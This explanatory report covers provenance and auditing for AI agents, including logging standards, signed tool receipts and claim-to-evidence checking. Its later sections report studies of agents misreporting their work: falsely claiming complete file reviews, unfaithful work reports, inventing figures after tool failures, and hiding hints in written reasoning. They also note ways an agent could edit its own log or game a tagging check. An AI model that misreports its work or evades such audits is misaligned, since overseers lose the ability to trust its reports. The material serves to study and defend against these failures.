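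In *Computer Simulation, Measurement, and Data Assimilation* (2015), Parker argues that a simulation alone is not a measurement, though it can be part of a process that produces one. She also accepts that some practices are hard to classify. A reasonable convention is to label a processed reading as observed if the data determine the result and somebody has tested the processing against a reference. The corrected rain gauge reading can meet both conditions. A reanalysis value usually can't, so it counts as simulated. Its record should still list the observations behind it, because they may largely determine the value when there are many of them.

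The distinction also matters for AI forecasts. ECMWF's *Reanalysis* explains that developers around the world have trained weather models on ERA5. The "past weather" these models learned from was therefore partly a model's output.

### Computed and experimental protein structures

Protein databases separate the two kinds more clearly. The Protein Data Bank (PDB) archives three-dimensional protein structures determined by experiments such as X-ray crystallography. RCSB PDB, the American organisation that distributes this archive, also offers computed structure models, which programs such as AlphaFold predict from a protein's amino acid sequence. These models are useful because millions of proteins have no experimentally determined structure.

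A search on RCSB.org returns only experimental structures unless the user moves a slider to include computed ones. This is a good default because a user who doesn't know the distinction won't pick up a prediction by accident. RCSB PDB explains that a dark blue flask icon marks each experimental structure and a cyan computer icon marks each computed one.

The two kinds also come with different evidence of quality. RCSB PDB's *Assessing the Quality of 3D Structures* describes checking how well an experimental structure agrees with the data from its experiment and whether its geometry is chemically reasonable. A computed model has no experimental data of its own. Its pLDDT score, from 0 to 100, is the prediction program's own estimate of its confidence in the position of each amino acid. The online textbook *molviz education* advises looking for an overall value of at least 70.

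An experimental structure is also a model, since researchers build it to fit their data, but its scores, unlike a prediction's, compare it with measurements of that protein. A pLDDT of 90 can be good reason to trust a prediction, but it doesn't mean anyone has examined the protein. One overall score isn't enough either, because quality varies within a model. RCSB PDB's *Computed Structure Models* notes that the parts based on existing experimental structures are likely to be more accurate. The textbook repeats RCSB PDB's advice to use an experimental structure whenever one exists.

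An icon on a web page doesn't help an agent that downloads structures through a program, so the agent's log should store each structure's type and scores along with its coordinates.

### Simulated survey respondents

The school's agent had no source for its remark that most families already use filters. Suppose it tries to fix this by prompting a language model to answer a questionnaire 500 times, each time as a parent of a particular age, income and district, and the family has a filter in 62% of the answers. The claim is now simulated instead of merely plausible, because the agent can record the run that produced it. But the 62% describes only the language model's output, since no real family answered the questionnaire.

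Researchers call this method silicon sampling, and it sometimes works well. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a study of 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. The simulated answers ranked the products by likelihood of purchase about 90% as reliably as the same people would when asked twice. In another study, cited in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), models given the transcript of a two-hour interview with each person predicted survey answers 85% as accurately as people repeated their own.

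But the same paper also cites evidence that simulated answers vary less than human ones. Accuracy can also depend on the group being simulated. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites research in Singapore that found much lower accuracy for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44 than for some other groups.

Even when the totals for every question match, the simulated people may not resemble real ones. In a survey with two yes-or-no questions, half of the humans might say yes to both and half no to both. If every simulated respondent says yes to exactly one question, and they split evenly between the two, each question still gets 50% yes, but no simulated respondent gives the same pair of answers as any human.

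Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this with 100 questions from each of two surveys of US residents, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. They compared humans with simulated respondents matched to them on characteristics such as age and sex. For each human, they measured the distance to the most similar simulated respondent. They took the 95th percentile of these distances and divided it by the same figure for distances between humans. A result of 1 means the simulated group covers the humans as well as another human sample would, and higher values mean worse coverage.

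| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Statistical model with links between pairs of questions | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the human totals | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six language models | 1.199–1.275 | 1.277–1.370 |

All six language models did worse than drawing each answer separately, a method that ignores any connection between a person's answers. The comparison favors the statistical methods, because they used the real answers of the people in the test and the language models didn't. The main tests also used fairly small language models. In a smaller test, the stronger models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly better than separate draws on the election survey, but no language model in any setting beat the statistical model with linked questions.

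These findings are compatible with the good result for personal care products, because ranking products requires only accurate averages, while studying which opinions go together requires realistic individuals. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other, and neither shows that a language model can correctly report how many families at one school own a filter. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) therefore bases the choice between trusting, correcting and abandoning simulated answers on human evidence about the specific target.

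Survey organisations have begun to respond to AI-generated polls. FiftyPlusOne, a website that combines political polls, expects many more of them and announced in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) that it isn't collecting them. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended its ethics code, *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), in June 2026. Under the code, only human beings count as participants, and researchers must identify any cases that AI created. They should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". Researchers describing a sample that mixes people and simulated respondents must disclose the mix and give the number of human responses.

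Researchers must also describe how they generated the responses, what task the AI performed, and at which steps people validated its output, or state that the task or the validation is unknown. The code requires the name and parameters of any AI platform that sorts human answers into categories, but it does not specifically require the model's version or settings for generated responses. A researcher could therefore comply with the code while describing a simulation too vaguely for anyone to repeat it.

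### The minimum record for a simulated claim

The record of a simulated claim needs at least six items. The table lists them for two invented cases, the plumbing model that predicted a lead level of 3 micrograms per litre and the 500 simulated parents.

| Item | Plumbing model | Simulated parents |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Name and version of the plumbing software | Full name and release of the language model |
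| Inputs | The reading of 12, the pipe lengths and the new pipe material | The questionnaire and each parent's characteristics |
| Parameters | Water temperature and hours the water stands in the pipes | The prompt and the sampling settings |
| Random seed | The seed for each run | The seed if the provider offers one, and every raw answer |
| Validation data | Readings before and after pipe replacement in 40 houses, with a typical error of 2 | None |
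| Is this case within the validated range? | No, because the school is much larger than the houses | Not determined |

Small changes to a simulation's inputs can greatly change its results. In a European survey described in *Answering the persona, not the person*, adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and actual country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Other settings may matter less. When Kumagae and Kaneko varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, their measure changed by at most 0.033 for any model. The record should include every setting, since nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter.

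The random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. With the same seed, software and inputs, an outsider can usually repeat a run exactly. This shows that the result came from the simulation, but not that the underlying model is correct. One seed can also produce an unusual result by chance, so it is better to use several seeds and record how much the results vary. Companies that host language models may not let users set a seed, and may change or withdraw a model, so the raw answers are worth keeping.

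The validation data should include the size of the errors. If a typical error is 2 micrograms per litre, a prediction of 3 is much less reassuring for a school that needs to stay below 5.

The hardest item to fill in is whether the present case falls within the validated range, and Bhadra and colleagues' results for the children's scans show why it matters. Checking each input separately is not enough. If the developers tested the plumbing model on small old buildings and large new ones, but never on a large old one, the school's size and age could each fall within the range even though the combination was untested.

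The agent told the school that replacing the pipe "would bring the level to 3". With this record, it could have written, "A plumbing model tested only on houses predicts a level of 3 after replacement, with a typical error of 2 in those houses."

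## Recording what an AI system did

The school's agent can report the plumbing model's version and inputs only if some program saved them when the simulation ran. The harness is responsible for saving them. It consists of all the code that runs between one call to the language model and the next. This code reads and carries out the language model's requests, formats the results and assembles the text for the next call. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) identifies the harness as the place where a system produces or loses its audit evidence.

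### From a request to a log entry

For the laboratory query, capture takes five steps.

1. The model writes a request. The recorder stores it word for word, with the time and the model's name and version.
2. The harness decides whether to run it. If a person has to approve the request, the recorder stores who did so and when.
3. Other software runs the query. The recorder stores what the harness actually sent, everything the database returned, and any error.
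4. The harness passes the result to the model. It may shorten or reformat the result first, so the recorder also stores what the model received.
5. The model writes its answer, and the recorder stores the text under an identifier that other records can refer to.

Step 4 is easy to overlook. Suppose the database returns 500 old readings and the harness passes only the first 100 to the agent. The agent may then report that no earlier reading was above 12, even though row 300 holds a 15. If the log contains both the full result and the shortened one, an outsider can see that the harness caused the error.

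Here is an invented entry for the query that returned the 12.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Position | Entry 7 of run 31 |
| Model | Full name and release of the language model |
| Tool | lab_results, version 2.3 |
| Request | Site: the school; substance: lead; dates: 1–5 March |
| Approval | Not required |
| Start and finish | 5 March, 10:14:07.12 and 10:14:07.46 |
| Result | One row: sample 0417, kitchen tap, 3 March, lead 12 µg/L |
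| Passed to the model | The whole row, unchanged |
| Hash of the result | SHA-256, beginning 9f2c |
| Files written | lead_march.csv, with its own SHA-256 hash |
| Error | None |

The entry shows that the database returned 12 on 5 March. The recorder's clock supplied only the time of the query, and the laboratory supplied both the reading and the sampling date. The entry would look the same if the laboratory had mixed up two bottles, so the sample number is worth storing. A doubtful reader can use it to check the laboratory's records.

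Existing logs often record much less. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study that replayed agents' logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action.

### The W3C PROV model

A log lists events in order, but someone who doubts a claim needs to know which events it depended on. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, provides a general vocabulary for describing these dependencies. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a building or an idea. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for what happened, so the school, the laboratory and the AI are all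 agents.

Relations connect the three types.

| Relation | Meaning | In the school's case |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to use an entity | The query used the laboratory's database |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing an entity | The query generated the row with the 12 |
| wasInformedBy | One activity used something that another generated | The query informed the writing of the answer |
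| wasDerivedFrom | One entity influenced the making of another | The sentence about the 12 derives from the row |
| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity | The AI agent ran the query |
| wasAttributedTo | An entity is credited to an agent | The answer is the AI agent's |
| actedOnBehalfOf | An agent acted under another's authority | The AI agent acted for the school |

Derivation is the hardest relation to record, because software can log use and generation automatically but derivation takes a further judgement. The W3C standard deliberately leaves open how to make that judgement. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. The work of painting used that paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Similarly, the school's agent had the laboratory's row in its input when it wrote that most families use filters. A program that linked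 every output to every input as a derivation would wrongly record this guess as derived from the laboratory's row.

Even a correct derivation link shows only that a source influenced a claim, and the source may not support it. PROV also has no standard field for whether a claim is observed, inferred or simulated. Its entities may be "real or imaginary", so one of the nonexistent works cited in Deloitte's report could have a valid PROV history. Developers can add their own attribute to mark the plumbing result as simulated, but other software may not recognize it.

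PROV can describe the record itself. A bundle is a named set of provenance statements that counts as an entity, so it can have an author and a date. A reader could use the author information to tell which statements a recorder wrote and which the model wrote.

### PROV-AGENT's prompts and model calls

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents by adding types for the agent, each tool run and each model call. A model call uses a prompt and a model, and generates a response. The model's entry includes settings such as temperature. If a tool run depended on a model call, a wasInformedBy link connects the two.

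Developers add a marker above a tool's code so that the software saves the tool's inputs and outputs whenever it runs. They also add a wrapper around the connection to the model, which saves each prompt and response. If a developer forgets to mark a tool, the software won't make this record of its runs.

The motivating case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings for the next one, and a language model chooses which settings to use. Each choice affects later choices, so one error can spread through the whole part. The links let an engineer trace a bad decision back to the prompt and the sensor data, and forward to every layer it affected.

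The demonstration used an imitation of this workflow because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. Souza and colleagues showed which questions the records could answer but did not measure how often people found the true cause of an error.

The extension still does little to separate kinds of claim. In the printer example, the sensor readings and the physics model's predictions have the same type, DomainData. Someone who follows the links can see that the readings came from a sensor and the predictions from a simulation, but a list of the data objects would mix them. Each response is also a single object, so if the school's agent wrote its four sentences in one response, all four would share one history.

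### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Many companies already monitor their software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do. It stores each operation as a span, a timed record with named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for model calls and tool calls.

The fields for a model call include the model requested, the model that responded, the temperature and the random seed. Recording both models is helpful because a request for "gpt-4" may go to a particular dated release. The provider field is less dependable. Many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the software may record the wrong provider.

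Under the conventions, software should not save instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they can be large and may contain personal information. Recording a tool's arguments and results is also opt-in. With the default settings, the school's log would show that the agent ran lab_results for 0.34 seconds without an error. It would omit the query and the 12. Someone could use this log to find a slow tool, but not to label the claim about lead as observed.

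For systems with sensitive or bulky data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the contents in separate storage with its own access controls and putting a reference to them on the span. This would work well for provenance if the stored contents last as long as people rely on the claims.

The conventions also have a field for an evaluator's label, such as "correct" or "not_relevant". The label doesn't record what the output was based on, so a lucky guess could be labelled "correct". The conventions were still marked as in development, and OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* now directs readers to a separate repository for them.

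### The K-Dense BYOK recorder

PROV-AGENT's capture code runs inside the agent's own program. In K-Dense BYOK, the research assistant from Brueckner and colleagues, the application surrounding the agent writes the log instead. For every tool call, the application adds one line of plain text that records the tool, its inputs, the time, the run, the model in use, and the files the call read or wrote, with a SHA-256 hash of each file.

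The agent has no tool for writing to this log, but it might still be able to edit the file by running a command, unless something else blocks it. The log sits in the project folder, and the agent runs commands with all the permissions of the researcher's account. Storing the log where the agent's account cannot write would be safer.

Linking a tool call to its files is easy when the call includes the file's name, as it does with an editing tool. A command such as "run analysis.py" could change any file, so the recorder compares the working folder before and after the command runs. It then gives each link between a step and a file one of three labels.

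| Label | When the recorder uses it |
|---|---|
| Observed | The tool named the file, or the folder comparison showed a change that no neighbouring step could account for |
| Inferred | The comparison showed a change, but a neighbouring step might account for it |
| Declared | Only the model asserted the link; the recorder never upgrades this label |

Two of these words also name kinds of claim, which could easily mislead a reader. K-Dense's labels apply to the link between a step and a file, not to the file's contents. If the plumbing simulation saved its prediction of 3 in a results file, the link could be "observed" even though the prediction is a simulated claim.

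The hashes also help detect when a file has changed since the agent cited it. For example, the agent might describe a chart in its notes, then fix a bug and redraw the chart, so that the notes describe the old version. The application marks each cited file as current if its contents match the record, stale if they have changed, and unverified if it cannot confirm either. It also flags citations that are older than the latest version of the file. It does not treat a matching size and modification time as proof that a file is unchanged.

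The recorder has fixed limits and marks any step that exceeds one instead of silently dropping information. It compares at most 20,000 files, hashes files of up to 512 MB, and stores at most 200 file links per step. It shortens tool inputs longer than 4 KB to a preview, which could cut off an important part of a long query.

The largest gap is the software environment. The log does not record the random seeds or the versions of Python and the software libraries, so it shows which step produced a file but omits details needed to reproduce it. Research by people has the same weakness. Brueckner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Samuel and Mietchen of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks (documents that combine code and results) whose declared software could be installed. Only 1,203 ran without error, and 879 gave the original result. The most common cause of failure was libraries that were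 missing or could not be imported.

Most of the other gaps arise because the recorder watches the folder from outside. A very quick command can finish before the recorder first scans the folder, so its changes may go unrecorded. The recorder also misses a rewrite that leaves both a file's size and its modification time unchanged.

### A comparison with two other platforms

In July 2026 K-Dense's developers compared their assistant with two commercial services, Anthropic's Claude Science and Phylo's Biomni Lab. They gave all three systems the same 20 research prompts, in fields from oncology to seismology, with no follow-up messages. An AI judge, Grok 4.5, scored each delivered folder for scientific quality and for research execution, which covers whether an outsider could rerun, trace and audit the work.

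| | K-Dense BYOK | Claude Science | Biomni Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality, % of available points | 86.0 | 74.8 | 64.9 |
| Research execution, % of available points | 64.5 | 26.0 | 38.3 |
| Folders with a record of the software environment | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

K-Dense and Claude Science both ran Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference between them probably comes more from the surrounding software than from the model. The gap in execution was more than three times the gap in quality, and K-Dense came first on execution for every prompt.

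None of this tests the log, because the judge scored the delivered files. K-Dense earned its points with environment records that the agent wrote itself, which is the kind of record the log is meant to improve on. An automated check of the folders rarely found a list of files with hashes from any platform, and it did not count the hashes in K-Dense's log.

The size of the lead is also open to doubt. K-Dense's employees designed the scoring, ran the test and sell a competing service. The single judge scored each folder once and could tell from the files which platform had made it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Science keeps the code and environment behind each figure inside the application, but K-Dense's employees did not check there. Their result does show that a colleague who received only the folders exported from Claude Science would not have had that record of the code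 and environment.

### The dispute over recording reasoning

Tool calls alone don't show why an agent made them. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, argue that a system must record the reasons while the agent is working. Their proposal, the Agent Execution Record, adds three fields to each step: the intent (why the agent chose the action), the observation (what it concluded from the result) and the inference (how that changes its strategy). It also stores each version of the agent's plan and what prompted any revision.

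They give the example of an agent investigating a database that users cannot reach. In one run it checks the program that accepts connections because it is working through every layer in order, and in another because an error message pointed there. The tool calls are identical, so nobody can recover the reason from them. The model's text may omit the reason or include one made up afterwards. Even when the reason is there, the wording varies too much between runs for easy comparison across thousands of cases.

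This is a good argument that the records will be uniform, but a weaker one that they will be true. A model can make up a reason in a field labelled "intent" as easily as in a paragraph, and Vispute and Kadam concede that the fields record only what the agent reports about itself. They defend such reports by comparing them to doctors' case notes and judges' written opinions, which are also self-reported but still useful.

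Brueckner and colleagues are more sceptical and regard a model's account of its own reasoning as unreliable. They cite, among other studies, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025), in which models that had used a hint planted in a question often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

A simpler example comes from Vispute and Kadam's own deployment, where an agent reported that it had searched the Montreal region but its tool call had specified Ashburn. To catch such errors, they propose three independent recorders: one between the agent and its tools, one for typed commands, and one for changes to files. The agent can read the recorders' logs but not change them. Another program compares the logs with the agent's account and calculates a fidelity score from 0 to 1, based on mismatches such as invented or hidden calls. The score covers only actions.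 If an agent says it ran a test to rule out a network fault, the logs can confirm that it ran the test but not its reason for doing so.

The sample record in their paper also shows how a written account can go beyond its evidence. In the first step, the agent looks up the database's network name and gets three addresses. The observation field lists all three as "responding", and the final verdict cites this step to reject a network fault because "All nodes reachable". But a lookup like this only returns addresses and doesn't show that anything at them will respond. Readers can see the error only because the record keeps the tool's output next to the agent's reading of it.

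A reasoning entry is probably best labeled as a reported claim with the model as its source. It is good evidence of what the agent wrote and a useful lead for an auditor, but it should not count as an observation, even if the field is called "observation".

K-Dense's assistant keeps the two apart in roughly this way. Besides the log, it has a notebook where the agent writes hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions. Corrections leave the original entry in place. A hypothesis's displayed status comes from the most recent observation that supports or refutes it. A hypothesis with ten careful supporting observations followed by one poor refuting one would therefore be labelled "refuted", so a reader should open the entries and not rely on the status.

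### The cost of recording

Writing a log entry takes very little time compared with running a language model. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports measurements from a system that checks permissions, scans for sensitive content and writes an audit entry at each tool call. When the log was kept in memory, the median write took 39 to 56 microseconds across five models. The checks and writes together took at most 0.008% of any round's running time.

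A log in memory can disappear in a crash, so the figure for a real product that writes to a database is more informative. Its median write took 6.34 milliseconds, over 100 times longer than a write to memory but still short compared with rounds that typically lasted several seconds. The estimate is based on only 20 writes and excludes comparing folders or hashing large files. Souza and colleagues give no overhead figure for PROV-AGENT.

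Storage may be a bigger concern. Vispute and Kadam estimate 25 to 130 KB for their record of a ten-step investigation, compared with about 560 KB for a system that saves the whole history at every step. Both figures come from a stylised example, and a single large query result could exceed either. The privacy risk is harder to quantify. A log detailed enough to check a claim about a patient will contain the patient's data.

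### What escapes capture

A recorder outside a program captures only the program's inputs and outputs. If the school's agent runs a script that averages 40 readings, the log can show the input file and the average, but not that the script skipped six readings with missing units. Saving the script helps, because someone can read it or rerun it.

Work done on outside systems is harder to trace. K-Dense's assistant can send heavy calculations to rented cloud machines, but its provenance log does not yet include those steps. In the school's case, any records of calibration and sample handling are in the laboratory's own systems. The agent's log can store a job or sample number, but only the service that did the work can supply the other details.

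Delegation also leaves gaps in the record. When K-Dense's main agent hands work to a specialist agent, the application reconstructs what happened from the specialist's own record and hashes the files when it collects them. A matching hash later shows only that a file has not changed since collection. If the specialist passes part of the job to another agent, the main agent's record does not include that work.

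A user's software can save the prompt sent to a hosted model and the response, but not the computation between them, which runs on the provider's machines. Sometimes the user doesn't even know which model produced the response. Biomni Lab, for example, does not name the model behind its most capable setting, and Phylo says that it matches models to tasks. A perfect log of the school's agent would show when the model wrote that most families use filters and what text it had been given, but not what in its training led it to write that sentence.

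## Linking each claim to the record that supports it

A log can contain the number in a claim without supporting the claim. The school's agent wrote "Lead was 12 micrograms per litre on 3 March", and its log contains a query that returned 12, so a reader will probably assume that the sentence came from the query. But suppose the laboratory had found 15 micrograms of lead and 12 of copper, and the agent mixed them up. The sentence would be false, even though the log was accurate, the answer could cite it, and a search of the log for "12" would succeed.

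Agents usually show which tools they called and what they concluded, but not which result supports which statement. *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) calls this the provenance gap.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong results

Mix-ups like this seem to be common. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied 135 research papers that nine AI agents had written for a benchmark, along with the files the agents left behind. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the papers for integrity. The researchers labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, although people often describe such failures as invented data.

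Checking that a number appears somewhere in the files is a poor test, because it accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers. For example, one agent reported a result of 0.1000, a value that occurs 24 times in its files. The entry whose description best matched the agent's sentence was a configuration setting.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that compares words as well as numbers.

1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the number in the paper.
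2. It scores each match by how many words the entry's label and file path share with the text around the number.
3. It repeats the search for ten decoys, which are nearby values such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for a reported 0.4583.
4. It certifies the number only if its best score reaches a threshold of 0.12 and beats every decoy's score.

If C is the set of words around the claim and E is the set of words describing the entry, the score is

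|C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|).

Suppose the words around the 12 are "lead, kitchen, tap, March". An entry described as "lead, kitchen, tap, result" shares three of them, and the two sets together contain five different words, so it scores 3/√20, or 0.67. The copper entry, "copper, kitchen, tap, result", scores 2/√24, or 0.41. The real checker skips whole numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The copper entry still passes the threshold, so the checker can accept a wrong entry if no better match exists.

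People judged 78 of the 85 certified claims (92%) to be traceable to the right result. The checker certified only about 23% of all claims, but most of the uncertified claims were traceable too (57% in one sample and 72% in another). A failure to certify is therefore a reason to look more closely, not proof of an error. A language model given the same evidence found more of the traceable claims than the checker did, but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

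All of this means working out the links after the agent has finished. The job is easier if software records each link as the agent writes.

### Receipts and tags in NabaOS

In Basu's NabaOS, the harness creates a receipt every time it runs a tool, signed with a secret key that the model can't access. For the laboratory query, the receipt would look roughly like this.

| Field | In the school's case |
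|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique code for this call |
| Tool name | lab_results |
| Input hash | SHA-256 of the query |
| Output hash | SHA-256 of the raw result |
| Result count | 1 |
| Facts | Kitchen tap; 3 March; lead 12 µg/L |
| Time and duration | 5 March, 10:14:07; 340 milliseconds |
| Signature | A code computed with the secret key |

The facts are the parts of the output that the software will later compare with the answer. Each tool has its own rules for extracting them. If the rules for the laboratory's database left out the sampling date, the software would have nothing to compare "3 March" with.

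The harness then gives the model the raw result and the receipt's identifier, and instructs it to tag each factual claim with one of the Nyaya-based categories and the receipt it relied on. A verification program runs that category's check against the receipts. For a claim tagged as tool output, it finds the receipt, checks its signature, and compares the claimed count and facts with the recorded ones. For an inference, it looks for the premises among the recorded facts. A claim of absence passes only if the result count is zero. Basu's step-by-step protocol has no procedure for checking analogies. The user sees the answer with ratings such as "Fully Verified", "Partial" or "Ungrounded".

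Receipts are unavailable when another company's agent does the work and the harness has no access to its tool calls. NabaOS instead fetches the cited pages again, repeats calculations, looks for inconsistent dates and checks important facts against other sources. This takes 200–500 milliseconds, while checking receipts takes under 15 milliseconds.

### Results on planted errors

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 constructed scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 1,200 contained a planted error and 600 were clean. NabaOS detected 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios. The best alternative, a classifier that looks for warning signs in the response, detected 68% with 10% false alarms.

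| Planted error | Detected by NabaOS |
|---|---|
| The agent cites a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| The agent reports finding nothing when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| The agent changes a fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| The agent gives the wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| The agent presents an inference as a fact from the tool | 82.3% |
| The agent cites a web page it never fetched | 78.4% |

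These figures are hard to reconcile with the headline rate of 91%. Each of the six error types had 200 cases, so the overall rate should be the average of the six rates, which is about 87%. The software also let through 6% of the invented tool calls, which is odd because looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail. Perhaps it sometimes missed the claim in the text.

Two-thirds of the scenarios contained an error, which is probably a far higher share than in ordinary use. If 50 of 1,000 real answers contained one, NabaOS would catch about 46 of them at its headline rates and raise 38 false alarms on the other 950. Roughly 45% of its alarms would then be false.

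The ratings helped distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones. Claims rated "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the exceptions came from tools returning wrong data. Claims rated "Ungrounded" were still correct 71.2% of the time, so a merely plausible claim is often true.

### Dependence on honest tags

NabaOS can catch an invented tool call or a wrong count without the model's help, but catching an inference presented as a fact depends partly on the model tagging it correctly. If the school's agent tagged "the supply pipe is lead" as tool output, NabaOS would have to compare the sentence with the recorded facts, which Basu describes as less reliable. A model that always used the "tool output" tag could get around this check. Some models also left the tags out, with compliance ranging from about 85% for open-weight models to 92% for Claude. NabaOS treated every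 untagged response as ungrounded.

The planted errors are another weakness, as Basu acknowledges. Changing "3 emails" to "5 emails" makes a clear test case, but the errors agents make on their own may be subtler.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, give reason to doubt that agents will tag sentences honestly. They asked 12 models to review sets of files and report the scope of their review. They didn't pressure the agents to lie or plant errors in their reports. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent failed to open every file. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Tagging sentences is a different task, but an agent that misreports which files it opened may well misreport which statements it inferred.

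Their method also shows how to check a claim without trusting the agent. The software counted a file as opened as long as at least one line unique to that file appeared in a tool's output, which is a lenient test. It could then check a claim like "I reviewed every file" against the log, although an AI judge still had to decide what each report claimed.

Some natural errors don't involve a count or a field that a receipt could hold. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 reports (37%). One agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but its code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. A detector built for such errors had an F1 score of 88.9%, compared with 67.9% for a simpler method. (F1 combines the share of flagged claims that are really unfaithful with the share of unfaithful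 claims that the detector flags.)

Failed tools create a further problem, which none of Basu's six error types covers. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) gives the example of a bank tool that returns an unreadable balance. The agent might invent a figure, such as $4,182.30, or falsely tell the user that it cannot access account balances, when the tool can retrieve them but this call failed. A log of the failed call would help expose both errors.

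### What the signature covers

Basu prints this formula for the signature:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | time, secret key).

HMAC is a method for computing a short code from a message and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can produce the right code for a new message.

Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the signature formula leaves out the count, the duration and the extracted facts. The verification program checks the agent's claims against the count and the facts. If the software follows the formula, someone who can edit stored receipts could change the lead level from 12 to 2 and the signature would still match.

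The output hash limits the damage, because anyone who has kept the raw result can check it against the hash and extract the facts again. The gap matters little for catching the model's own mistakes, since the model can't edit the receipts, but it matters more to an outside auditor. Adding the missing fields to the formula would be an easy fix.

The shared key is harder to work around. HMAC uses the same key to create a code and to check it, so anyone who can verify a receipt can also forge one. If the school gave the water company its key to check receipts, the company could also make new ones that nobody could tell from the school's. A digital signature avoids this because its public key can check signatures but not create them.

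### Accurate records of misleading output

A receipt can match a tool's output exactly and still mislead. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for an archive at the Pilsudski Institute in New York. Its search tool returned at most 20 documents, so the output for the year 1920 began with "Found 20 document(s)" although 4,772 matched. A receipt that took its count from this output would confirm an agent's false claim that the archive held 20 matching documents.

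Claims of absence had the same problem. Another tool read only the first million characters of a document but reported that it had searched the full text. In 7 of the archive's 14 longest documents, at least one term appeared only beyond that point. A search for that term returned nothing, so NabaOS's absence check would pass a false claim that the document didn't contain it.

Jeffries tested whether AI verifiers could catch such errors. Three models judged false answers after seeing either the original tool output or a version reworded to disclose its limits. When the original output was misleading about coverage, totals or estimates, the models accepted the false answer all 90 times with the original wording and rejected it all 90 times with the repaired wording.

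Better wording helped much less with a fourth defect. The archive numbered its documents and its scanned pages separately, and nearly every document number was also a valid scan number for an unrelated item, so a wrong link usually opened a real page. Agents misused the numbers in 94% of answers, even when the output labelled the numbering system. Software that checks links should confirm both that an identifier exists and what kind of thing it refers to.

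Verifiers' judgments also depend on what they are asked. In a separate test with 46 false answers, verifiers given the missing facts still accepted 61% when asked whether the answer was supported, but none when asked whether it was correct. Verifiers given only the tool output accepted nearly all of the answers with either question.

### Fixing the link in "Actions with Receipts"

In NabaOS, the model names the receipt behind each claim, but the receipt's signature does not cover the claim, so someone could later attach the receipt to a different claim. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) addresses this by hashing the claim and its evidence together.

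- **The claim:** its exact wording and position in the answer, down to the first and last character.
- **The source passage:** the document, the position of the passage, and its exact text.
- **The source's state:** which version the agent saw, and whether it had permission to see it.
- **The execution history:** every recorded event up to and including the answer, in order.

The software hashes these parts and then combines them:

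D = SHA-256(label ‖ history hash ‖ claim hash ‖ claim position ‖ evidence hash ‖ version hash).

The symbol ‖ means joining the items end to end, and the label is fixed text that identifies the format. To check a receipt, another program rebuilds every part from the saved files and recomputes D. Moving the receipt to another sentence or replacing the source with a newer version changes the result.

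Hu and colleagues started with valid receipts and swapped one part at a time, such as the claim, the evidence or the run. They detected 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions (99.6%). The five misses are slightly puzzling, because any change to the hashed material should change the hash.

In tests that swapped the claim, the combined receipt caught 99% of the substitutions. A citation and a separate log caught only 18%, or 23% when both had the same run number. The separate records missed most substitutions because each was still valid by itself. If someone replaced the school's sentence with "Lead was 2 micrograms per litre", the citation would still lead to a real row and the log would still be intact.

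A receipt takes up about 1.9 KB, and checking it takes less than half a millisecond. Rerunning the agent to see whether it produces the same history took about 17 seconds.

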